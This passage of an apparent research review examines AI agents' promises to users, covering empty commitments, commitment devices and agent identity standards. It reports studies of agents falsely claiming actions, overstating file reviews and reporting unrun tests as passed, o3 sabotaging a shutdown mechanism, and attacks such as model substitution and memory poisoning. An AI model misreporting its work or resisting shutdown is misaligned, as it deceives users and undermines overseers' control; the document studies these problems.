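Companies are a good precedent here because they show that a promiser needn't be a living thing, and that a community can create one by agreeing on rules about who speaks for it, what it owns and how to complain. Companies also resemble AI agents in some ways that make accountability difficult. They can replace every employee who remembers a promise, and an unscrupulous owner can close one company and open another with a similar name.

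But a company acts through people. When a bank promises to pay interest, its staff know what a promise is and can explain to the depositor why it hasn't paid, and some of them would be ashamed to cheat her. If the bank's reputation suffers, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so the sanction harms people. Schlangen makes this point about proposals to turn chatbots into legal persons. He says legal personality "bottoms out" in the responsibility of natural persons such as a chief executive, even where the law limits that responsibility, and he sees no chief executive volunteering to take it on.

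A defender of AI promising could reply that a company's members are incidental to its ability to promise. List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can form judgments about them, and has control over what it does. They take a group's attitudes to be more than a simple sum of its members' attitudes. If organisation is what counts, an AI agent organised in the right way would also qualify, even with no people in it. Yet a company forms its judgments about right and wrong through members who already understand such things, including what a promise is, and who can be hurt when the company breaks one. An AI agent with its own bank account has money, as a company does, but no such members. The law could still declare it a debtor and its creditors could empty the account, but after that they would have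 nobody to hold to the promise.

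## Checking that a promise can be kept, and arranging that it will be

An engineer can check whether anything will send a customer her refund on Friday without first deciding who owes it. The check requires a precise statement of the promise, and researchers on software agents developed a form for such statements long before chatbots began promising refunds.

### What a commitment consists of

In the early 1990s these researchers mostly used "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence in its own intentions. Later they turned to what one agent owes another. *Empty Commitments* adapts its definition from the computer scientists Munindar Singh, Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, and writes a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. The debtor must act within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the obligation first.

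In "You will have your $400 refund by Friday", the creditor is the customer, the action is paying her $400, and the window closes on Friday night. The sentence doesn't specify the condition, the release or the debtor. The condition might be that the warehouse has received the faulty appliance, or there might be none. If the appliance is still in a courier's van on Saturday, the refund is overdue only if receipt was not a condition. The release might be the customer's agreement to take a replacement, and the debtor could be the shop or the chatbot. The notation makes these gaps easy to see, but people still have to decide how to fill them.

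### Promises that nothing can carry out

*Empty Commitments*, published in October 2026, defines an empty commitment as an agent's promise to act after its current turn when nothing in its tools or runtime can carry the action out. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.) Software with access to the agent's configuration can detect an empty commitment before the user reads it, whereas a broken promise comes to light only after the time for keeping it has passed.

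Such promises fail in three ways. If a shop's chatbot promises to email a receipt but has no tool for sending email, that is a capability failure. If it promises to check on Thursday whether a payment has gone out but runs only when the customer writes, the failure is temporal. If it promises that a colleague will call the customer but has no way to pass on the request, the failure is agentive, because the promise depends on someone the chatbot can't commit to act.

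The right tool lets an agent keep its promise, but the agent still has to use it. A promise is anchored if the agent calls the tool in the same turn, for example by creating the reminder it has just promised, and unanchored if it doesn't. An agent can also make a false action claim by saying it has done something it hasn't, such as "Your refund has been issued" when it made no payment call.

To measure how often models do these things, the researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for later action: reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries, and remembering something for the next conversation. They put each request to models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or tickets that human staff would act on. The model played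 either a general assistant or a utility company's support agent. Its instructions either said nothing about what it could do between turns or accurately described this in a short paragraph.

Four open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) of 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses. As a general assistant with no tools and no information about their runtime, they failed in 45.9% of responses, with empty commitments accounting for 37.2 percentage points and false action claims for 8.7. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. A scheduler lowered the average to 14.8%, tickets to 23.7% and memory to 28.8%. Each ability removed only the failures it was relevant to, so a model with a scheduler still promised to send emails.

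Without tools, the support agent failed in 30.6% of responses, less often than the general assistant, but its failures matter more to a shop. Promises that a colleague or a team would act made up 27.3% of its commitments, against 1.3% for the general assistant. A model instructed to speak for an organisation makes promises on behalf of the people in it. When the researchers gave the agent a ticketing tool, the agentive failures disappeared.

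OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was tested as an example of a frontier model (one of the most capable available). It failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, and made no false action claim in 5,860 responses. It mostly said it couldn't do what the user wanted. With a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it left very few promises unanchored.

That contrast with the small models is less certain than it looks, because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every model's responses, including its own, and ran at different settings. Two people checked its labelling on 300 responses, both labelling 100 of them, but all 300 came from the four open-weight models. The two agreed almost perfectly with each other. Measured against their labels, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 92% of failures, but only 69% of the responses it flagged were failures. It tended to mislabel polite refusals and clarifying questions as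 empty promises. Discounting false alarms at that rate still leaves the small models with an estimated failure rate of at least 31.5%.

The choice of requests also pushes the rate up. Just over half came from templates the researchers wrote, and these produced failures in 51.7% of responses without tools, compared with 12.0% for requests drawn from customer-support messages. In real chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024, the researchers estimated only about 0.4 empty commitments per thousand replies, because few users then asked a chatbot to do anything later. The 45.9% is therefore the rate for small models when someone asks for later action, and it is a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations contain an empty promise.

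### What the repairs cost

The researchers tried three repairs on the open-weight models. The first, which took the least computation, was the short paragraph of facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second was a capability card with instructions for the model to call the right tool at once or say that it couldn't help. The third took the most computation, because it ran the checker on every finished reply and had the model rewrite any that the checker flagged. A repair that made models refuse everything would also remove every empty promise, so the researchers counted how often the models refused requests they could have carried out.

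| Repair | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The figures are percentage points for the general assistant. Rewriting did best, though with the memory tool it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points. None of the repairs got models to use the scheduler for every promise that needed it. Rewriting couldn't, because it changed only the words of a reply, not its tool calls. With rewriting, the customer still gets no reminder, but she at least knows not to wait for one.

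The check looks for a call to a suitable tool but does not compare the call's details with the promise, so a chatbot that promised a reminder for Friday and set one for Sunday would pass.

A larger limitation for somebody owed money is that the checker treats the agent as the debtor. The paper follows the philosopher John Searle in holding that a promise presupposes that the speaker can keep it. A chatbot without a payment tool fails that condition, but a shop that authorised the promise still owes the refund. The checker makes a chatbot's words safer to rely on but doesn't bind anyone to keep them. For example, rewriting "You will have your refund by Friday" as "I can't issue refunds" saves the customer from relying on a chatbot that can't help her, but it also removes a sentence she might have held the shop to.

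### Promises that agents could have kept

Checking an agent's configuration can't reveal whether it will neglect a promise it was able to keep when it made it. Even with working tools, an agent still has to act at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this over a simulated week in which agents carried on with one activity while deciding whether any postponed task was due. Across eight models and eight configurations, the best agent scored 65.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) treats remembering an intention and recognising when to act on it as separate problems, and observes that success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second.

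Agents may also break a promise because they gain by it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six standard games from game theory, in which each player announces a move and then chooses one privately. In one game, every player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, each token returns only half a token to the player who contributed it. A player who announces five and contributes none therefore ends up 2.5 tokens better off than if they had contributed all five, if the others do as they announced.

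On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for one of the Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of those to gain at its expense. For most models, the written reasoning behind most of these departures contained no acknowledgement that the model was departing from its announced move.

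But the researchers had assigned the announcements to the models. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and that its goal was to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That isn't obvious, because a model free to choose its announcement might announce what it meant to do anyway. The experiment does show that an announcement has little influence on these models when their instructions conflict with it. A shop that tells its chatbot to minimise refunds would be giving it such instructions.

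Models also break promises when little is at stake. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to open 50 files one at a time, without scripts or batch tools. Under the default wording, none did so in any of 60 sessions, although they agreed to in more than 90% of their replies. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed ten times out of ten and used a batch call every time. Compliance varied with the task. The models followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but followed one to mask personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time.

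Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards what a model writes without observing what it does, and offers a proof that such training makes the gap inevitable. The proof shows only that this training gives no reason to expect compliance, because two models that write the same text get the same reward even if only one follows the procedure. In the experiments, a single correction during the session restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default wording, and removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. Shin tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

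Newer models still misreport what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, collections of files to review. They generously counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model, but agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%).

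Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models in the same family were no more candid about incomplete work. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further copies that each take a part) improved coverage, but most of the reports that remained incomplete were still misleading. The tasks were designed to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all agent work.

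*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. Agents that stated a plan abandoned an average of 27.7% of its steps. A plan isn't a promise, though, and the programmers were no more likely to rework the code when an agent had strayed further from its plan. The agents' reports are more troubling, because a typical report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions, and the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none.

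### Promises that carry themselves out

If an agent may forget, change course or misreport, something else can keep its promise, such as a scheduled tool call. The chatbot schedules a $400 payment for Friday in the shop's payment system before telling the customer to expect it. An ordinary program then sends the money, regardless of what the model would write on Friday if asked. The shop can still cancel the payment or leave the account empty.

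The shop can give up that freedom by putting the $400 under the control of a program that the shop can't alter. The program pays the customer when the courier records the appliance as delivered, and returns the money to the shop if 30 days pass without a delivery. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can work like this. The money is the promised payment itself, unlike a deposit that the shop forfeits for breaking its word. This arrangement constrains the shop more tightly than any instruction to its chatbot could, but the program relies on the courier's record, so it would also pay for a correctly labelled box that didn't contain the appliance.

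Game theorists call such arrangements commitment devices. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä classifies the devices that advanced AI systems might use when they bargain with one another, and defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' expectations of one's future behaviour match one's own. This definition concerns prediction rather than obligation, so the driver counts as committed even though she owes nobody anything.

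One family of devices in the taxonomy lets others inspect the agent. In the simplest theoretical case, due to Moshe Tennenholtz, two players submit programs that can read each other's text. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, both earn 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

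Leskelä doubts that this will work for systems like today's, which developers train rather than design line by line, and whose workings may stay as hard to read as a brain's. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be readable could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand, where an inspector wouldn't think to look. Customers face a similar problem, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it will honour a refund, whereas a customer, or an expert acting for her, could read a twenty-line program that releases a payment.

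Other methods bring in third parties. A group of AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, whose only task would be to judge whether a commitment was sincere. Leskelä thinks it might take more resources than the bargains it made possible would be worth. Systems could also pass trust along a chain. If A and B can vouch for each other because they share components, and B and C can do so because they share a history, A and C can make agreements through B.

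The simple automatic device remains the easiest to verify, because it separates the commitment from the complicated agent that made it. Leskelä notes that it suits some commitments much better than others. A threat to destroy something needs only a trigger, while a fair trade may have terms that no simple mechanism can represent. A promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date is about as simple as a benign promise gets, but a payment program could not carry out a chatbot's promise to "sort this out".

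### Promising only one's own behaviour

Most refunds involve several parties. The chatbot writes the message, the accounts department approves the payment and a bank moves the money. Mark Burgess proposed Promise Theory in 2004 while working on software that let computers in data centres manage themselves. The theory starts from a rule about such cases, which *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) states as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

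An agent in this theory can be a person, a program or even a molecule, and a promise is an intention that it makes known to others. One agent offers something and another must separately accept it. If a shop offers refunds by bank transfer or voucher and the customer accepts only transfers or cash, the two have agreed on transfers, where the offer and the acceptance overlap. A promise that depends on somebody else takes more steps. Suppose the chatbot offers a refund if the accounts department approves it. The department must promise the chatbot a decision, and the chatbot must accept that promise and tell the customer that it is relying on it. Burgess holds that the conditional offer isn't a promise until these steps are complete.

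This explains why agentive failures are failures, and why a ticketing tool fixes them. The tool turns "a colleague will call you", which the chatbot can't promise, into a request that the staff have promised to act on. The same reasoning gives designers a practical test, which is to ask whether anyone has promised each link in the chain.

Burgess's rule concerns causes, and it is too strict as an account of who owes what because it excludes proxies, such as the girl who takes flour on credit for her father. Her words can't make him pay, but he still owes the money.

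The theory's treatment of failure has the same weakness. Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, the agent that receives an offer has the final say over the outcome and should arrange alternatives in case the offer falls through. He says it doesn't help to blame "the chatbot for a bad answer". This is sound advice for an engineer whose program relies on somebody else's server, because she can rent a second one, but the customer can't get her $400 from a different shop. If she has to bear the risk herself, the promise is worth no more to her than a guess. Burgess does separate this causal responsibility from culpability, which he leaves to norms and law, so Promise Theory is best read as a guide to building systems that seldom let people down.

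### When keeping the promise does harm

A device that guarantees a promise will be kept does so even when keeping it has become a mistake. Suppose the shop's system logs one returned appliance twice and schedules two refunds, or the customer changes her mind on Wednesday and asks for a replacement. An employee would notice and stop the payment, but a program that nobody can stop will still send the money on Friday.

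Leskelä gives graver examples, including a system the Soviet Union is thought to have built that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Leskelä points out that nuclear deterrence has led to near-launches by mistake because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather, and concludes that even a simple device requires a good understanding of the environment and the other parties, since someone has to choose the trigger in advance. Making agents better at binding themselves also makes their threats more credible, so the ability can do harm even when the devices work perfectly.

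The most direct remedy is to write the exceptions into the commitment. In the formal version, the condition can require that the warehouse has inspected the appliance, and the release can let the customer cancel the payment by pressing a button. This works for changes that somebody anticipated. For unforeseen changes, a program can wait two days between the trigger and the payment so that either side can object, or it can handle only small, routine refunds and leave the others to staff.

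Delegation offers more flexibility. Leskelä describes a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market, whatever that does to profits. Rivals can expect such a manager to resist a newcomer, but the manager can still respond to events. A shop could create a similar delegate by rewarding an agent for honouring valid refunds and not for saving money. Customers would have to trust that the shop had given the agent those incentives and wouldn't change them, which is much like having to trust the shop.

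All these remedies let someone use some judgment again, and whoever uses it can misuse it. If only the shop can stop the payment, the customer again depends on the shop's good faith. If only the customer can stop it, a double refund goes through unless she is honest. Requiring both to agree protects each from the other, but leaves them stuck when they disagree, unless they have named someone to decide. A payment program can allow only the exceptions its programmer anticipated, whereas a person who breaks a promise with a good enough excuse can explain it to the person she let down, and may be forgiven or asked to make amends.

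## Persistent identity: establishing which agent made the statement

A customer whose refund hasn't arrived can't demand an explanation, or accept an excuse, until she finds whoever promised it. If an AI agent promised it on Monday, then on Saturday she needs a way to trace the message to a system that is still running and to somebody who can pay her. Without that link, the shop can deny sending the message.

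### What could count as the same agent

Neither the instance that wrote "Friday" nor the model's weights would be easy to hold to the promise, since the instance may be gone by Saturday and many businesses use the same weights at once. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

The customer probably thinks the promise came from the persona, the named character that training and instructions produce. But the shop can give the same name and manner to a different model tomorrow, and a persona can change even within a conversation. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-style and philosophical exchanges made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. The whole system, with its instructions, tools and memory, best matches what made the promise,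 but it also has the most parts that someone can replace.

Asking an agent what it is doesn't settle which agent made a statement. Hu and colleagues summarise experiments in which Douglas and co-authors varied whether an AI system's identity was defined as the single instance, the weights, the persona or the whole system. Changing this definition altered the system's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. An interviewer's expectations also influenced how models described themselves. These results suggest that designers partly choose what counts as the agent, and that a model's description of itself may reflect what somebody has just told it.

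Experiments on shutdown show a similar sensitivity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held the only copy of them.

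Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The models may instead have been responding to wording that resembles stories about survival. Either way, what an agent counts as itself could affect how it handles promises. If its instructions identify it with a single conversation, it might not treat Friday's payment as its responsibility. An agent identified with the shop's whole service might look for unfulfilled promises made by earlier instances. Neither behaviour can be assumed without testing the agent.

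### How a counterparty checks an identifier

Many proposals give an agent an identifier that other people and programs can check, without settling what the agent really is. The usual tool is a signed digital credential. The shop's chatbot could use one as follows.

1. The shop proves to an issuer, perhaps a public registry or an industry body, that it is a real company with an address.
2. The shop's system creates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check the signatures.
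3. The issuer signs a credential that contains the public key, the name of the operator, the model, the agent's permissions (such as refunds of up to $500) and an expiry date. It could also include the agent's history. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors to attach safety certifications and past incidents to an agent's identifier.
4. The customer's software sends the agent a random number, and the agent's system signs it with the private key. The software checks this signature, the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the permissions cover $400. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't reuse an old reply.
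5. If somebody steals the key or the shop withdraws the agent, the issuer adds the credential to a public list of revoked ones, which the customer's software consults before relying on it. The issuer can also make credentials last only minutes and refuse to renew them.

This helps on Saturday only if the agent's system signed the promise as well as the random number, and the customer kept the signed message. Revocation should stop the agent from making new promises but should not erase the public key, because the customer needs it to show who signed the old one.

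The signature shows that the message came from a system holding the private key, but not which model composed the message or whether that was the model named in the credential.

### Three designs

Large computer networks use a standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) to identify running programs. Software that implements the standard checks a program's properties before issuing it a short-lived credential. The method can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and technologies, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rate SPIFFE the most mature option for establishing which program is communicating, but point out that it authenticates "the container and not the content". SPIFFE would confirm that the shop's approved program sent the refund message even if somebody had changed the program's instructions beforehand.

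In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the program itself. In their system, BAID, the owner first proves that he is a real person and registers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to alter. He then registers his agent there under an identifier computed from its program. Each time he uses the agent, it checks his biometric features, such as a fingerprint.

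When the agent deals with a stranger, it supplies a cryptographic proof. The stranger checks the proof against the identifier, the public input and the agent's output, and the check passes only if the registered program produced that output from that input. The check does not reveal the program's private data to the stranger. The agent also presents a credential showing that its owner permitted the transaction.

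BAID suits a personal assistant better than a shop's chatbot, because no single employee switches the chatbot on. It also proves only what happened inside the program. If the program sends the customer's question to a model on another company's server, the proof doesn't by itself establish which model answered. Protecting the owner's privacy can also cause a problem, because a customer who knows only that an agent has a verified owner still doesn't know whom to sue.

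*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attack in which somebody registers an agent properly, builds up a good record and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. Its framework, ABCD, combines four layers: a fingerprint of the model's code and origin, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic identifier and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. They argue that earlier schemes relied on an issuer to state which model an agent used, so an attacker who compromised the issuer could get a substitute approved. ABCD also checks whether the agent behaves as the registered model should, which could expose a substitute even if the issuer had approved it.

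Ramil and colleagues' proof that this detects tampering depends on assumptions about what the behavioural measurements can distinguish. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the check has to tolerate some variation. A substitute that behaved normally except when a refund exceeded $1,000 might pass the check for months.

| Design | What a successful check shows | How the identity ends | What might still change unnoticed |
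|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An approved program is running | The credential expires | Instructions and model |
| BAID | The registered program ran with its owner's permission | Revocation | Services outside the program |
| ABCD | The agent matches its registered model and behaviour, and a human delegated the task | Revocation, or the delegation expires | Rare or subtle changes in behaviour |

All three concern the agent that deals directly with the customer. If the chatbot passes her request to an accounts agent, which passes it to a payment agent, she also needs to know that each was entitled to act. OAuth, the standard that lets people give one online service limited access to another, handles a single delegation well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain, in which each agent should be able to pass on only the permissions it has received.

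### The standards in 2026

Most organisations do much less than these designs require. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If a refund agent and a sales agent use the same key, the signature on a promise can't show which agent made it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on the problem in February 2026. One question was whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The consultation drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

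According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles require each agent to have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

Security engineers like credentials that expire quickly, because a thief can't use them for long, but someone may need to find out which agent made a promise months earlier. A shop can meet both needs by giving its agent a lasting name and issuing short-lived credentials under it.

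Other bodies are working on parts of the system. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco, both in existing groups on delegation and program identity and in a new session on tracing what agents do. Her earlier survey, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), found less duplication between the main web and internet standards bodies than one might expect.

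China has announced a national standard with a single framework for managing agents' identities, and Estonia plans to assign agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The article also describes x401, a protocol from the company Proof that lets an online service request evidence of who authorised an agent.

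Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and how identification affects the people they act for. In a refund, the shop should have to disclose who it is, because it has made a promise to the public. The customer's personal assistant needs different treatment, because showing every shop the same permanent identifier could let the shops combine their records of what the customer buys.

### Thin and thick identity

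Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the connection between an AI system's acts and a responsible human. They illustrate the need for it with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection, and the assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult and employ models from several companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. One decision is logged under "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist. Thin identity would let investigators find out who sent each agent, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment.

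Arbel and colleagues argue that holding only an AI agent's operator liable isn't enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, for example, the company should pay if it encouraged the violence or could easily have prevented it. But the company usually doesn't want the violence and can't read its employees' minds, whereas the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it. An AI agent may likewise pursue aims that its operator neither gave it nor can see, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself, for example by taking money or computing power that it needs for its aims. They claim only that a capable agent would adjust its behaviour to avoid the loss, not that it would suffer.

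The penalty has to reach the right agent. This requires thick identity, which means picking out a stable unit with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

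So the number of agents depends on how goals are shared, which a registration number doesn't reveal. The seventeen copies in the story might be one agent or seventeen. Models from different companies might work together as one, and a copy might inherit only part of the original's memory. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends. NIST's requirement that each agent have its own identity gives it a separate name and permissions, but doesn't show that it is a single unit with shared goals. Arbel and colleagues hope such units would emerge if AI systems ran companies whose property they had reason to protect.

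The Wal-Mart comparison understates how much power operators have. A shop can rewrite its agent's instructions, remove its tools or replace it overnight, and Wal-Mart can't do the first two to an employee. Pressure on the shop should therefore affect its agent more directly than pressure on Wal-Mart affects its staff, though Shin's experiments with the 50 files show that instructing a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Thick identity is most useful for harms that no operator could reasonably have foreseen. It isn't needed for the refund, because a shop that authorised the promise owes the money even if it couldn't have predicted the message.

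### When the label stays and the agent changes

Hu and colleagues argue that existing identifiers attach to a label, such as a name, network address or digital wallet, while the configuration behind the label determines what the agent does. An operator can replace an agent's model without outsiders noticing. Hu and colleagues therefore question Chan and co-authors' comparison of agent identifiers to aircraft registration numbers, because an aircraft is physically stable, and modifying it requires recertification and leaves traces.

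They describe three ways to exploit this, which they call laundering:

- **Config-swap laundering:** the operator keeps a trusted name but changes what is behind it. A shop might replace a careful model with a cheaper one instructed to delay refunds.
- **Clean-slate laundering:** the operator abandons a name with a bad record and starts again under a new one.
- **Fork laundering:** somebody copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and runs it under another name. People may trust the copy because it behaves so much like the original.

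The model behind an agent can also change without any dishonesty, because developers routinely update models that other companies use. Current protocols do little to reveal such changes. In Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent presents a description that its operator wrote, and the protocol deliberately hides the agent's inner workings. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, so the operator can replace the software and keep the agent's record.

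Human businesses have a milder version of this problem. A restaurant can change its cook without changing its sign, and diners who come for the old cook's food will be disappointed. But they still know whose restaurant it is, and they can sue the owner if the new cook poisons them. Similarly, replacing an agent's model makes its past record a worse guide to its future behaviour but doesn't cancel its operator's existing obligations. The fact that an agent's configuration can change while its label stays the same therefore matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent than to someone who already has a claim against its operator.

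### Free names and forged ones

Shedding a bad reputation by taking a new name is an old problem on the internet. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a model in which strangers interact repeatedly and can freely change their names.

Suppose an agent sells repairs, making $20 on each honest job and $100 if it takes the money and does no work. If it can never change its name and customers avoid known cheats, cheating earns an extra $80 once but loses the $20 from every later job. Honesty is more profitable if the agent expects more than four later jobs. If a new name is free, the agent can cheat, change its name and cheat again.

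Customers can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers. Suppose they pay for an agent's first five jobs only after the work is done, and pay only what the work cost. A cheat now gives up $100 in profit to establish each new name and gains only $80 by ruining it, so cheating is no longer profitable. But an honest newcomer also gives up $100, because others can cheat and start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick found that when names are free, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers pay dues like these.

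*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes a related trick, in which one party pretends to be many. Suppose a repair agent's ten real customers have left six good ratings and four complaints. If its operator invents 90 customers who all leave good ratings, the share of good ratings rises from 60% to 96%, and the four complaints are easy to miss.

Requiring each rater to prove that it has its own computer, perhaps by solving a puzzle at the same time as the others, would help only if everyone had similar resources. An operator with 90 times the usual computing power could solve 90 puzzles and pass as 90 raters. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, identities can always be forged unless a trusted authority vouches for them. Hu and colleagues also cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful score can resist forged identities if it treats all names alike.

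AI agents make both tricks easier, because an operator can create a thousand of them in minutes and each can hold a convincing conversation. As with people, somebody has to limit how many names are available. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted body could give each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced, without revealing who the person is. For AI agents, this would mean giving one pseudonym to each operator instead of each agent. A shop could run a thousand agents, but all their records would count towards the shop's own.

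Thin identity therefore does more to prevent these frauds than a better way of telling agents apart would. But it works only as well as the registration of operators. As Arbel and colleagues note, many American states let people form limited liability companies without disclosing who owns them, so a determined cheat can still get a new name by paying to form a new company.

### Binding the identity to the configuration

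Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its configuration to stop operators from swapping the system behind a name. The link uses hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing one character of a file almost certainly changes its hash. The shop would register hashes of the model, instructions, tools and memory, and a counterparty would check a proof, similar to BAID's, that the running system matched them. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

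This means somebody has to decide how large a change makes a new agent, which Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem and leave unsolved. Memory is the hardest part of the configuration to handle. If the hash includes it, the chatbot becomes a new agent whenever it stores something a customer has said, and it never builds up a track record. If the hash leaves memory out, somebody can change the agent's behaviour without changing its identity, by planting false memories. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that did this through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. They doubt that an identity could realistically reflect every change as it happens.

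The size of an edit to an agent's instructions is a poor guide to how much its behavior will change. A hash of the instructions changes whether the edit corrects a spelling mistake in the returns policy or adds an order to refuse every refund. A short edit can also have a large effect. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times more toxic.

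Comparing behaviour might work better. An auditor could give the old and new versions the same 1,000 refund requests and treat them as the same agent if they decided fewer than ten differently. But somebody would have to justify that threshold, and the requests might not include the one situation where the versions differ. An operator who knew the test could also prepare for it.

How much an agent can change before it counts as a new one depends on why somebody wants to know. A bank that lets an agent move large sums may want a new evaluation after any change to its tools, while a customer asking about opening hours can ignore most updates. If a customer is already owed money, no change to the agent should cancel the debt. Otherwise, a shop could cancel all its outstanding refunds with an edit as small as correcting a comma. An evaluation can therefore expire when the configuration changes,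 but debts have to belong to somebody the change doesn't affect.

### If the model is upgraded on Wednesday

Suppose the chatbot promises the $400 on Monday, the developer retires the model on Wednesday, and the shop connects a newer one. If the promise was the shop's, the shop still owes the money, just as it would if a clerk had made the promise and then resigned. The developer doesn't owe it merely because it built the model, and neither does another shop that runs an exact copy of the old configuration.

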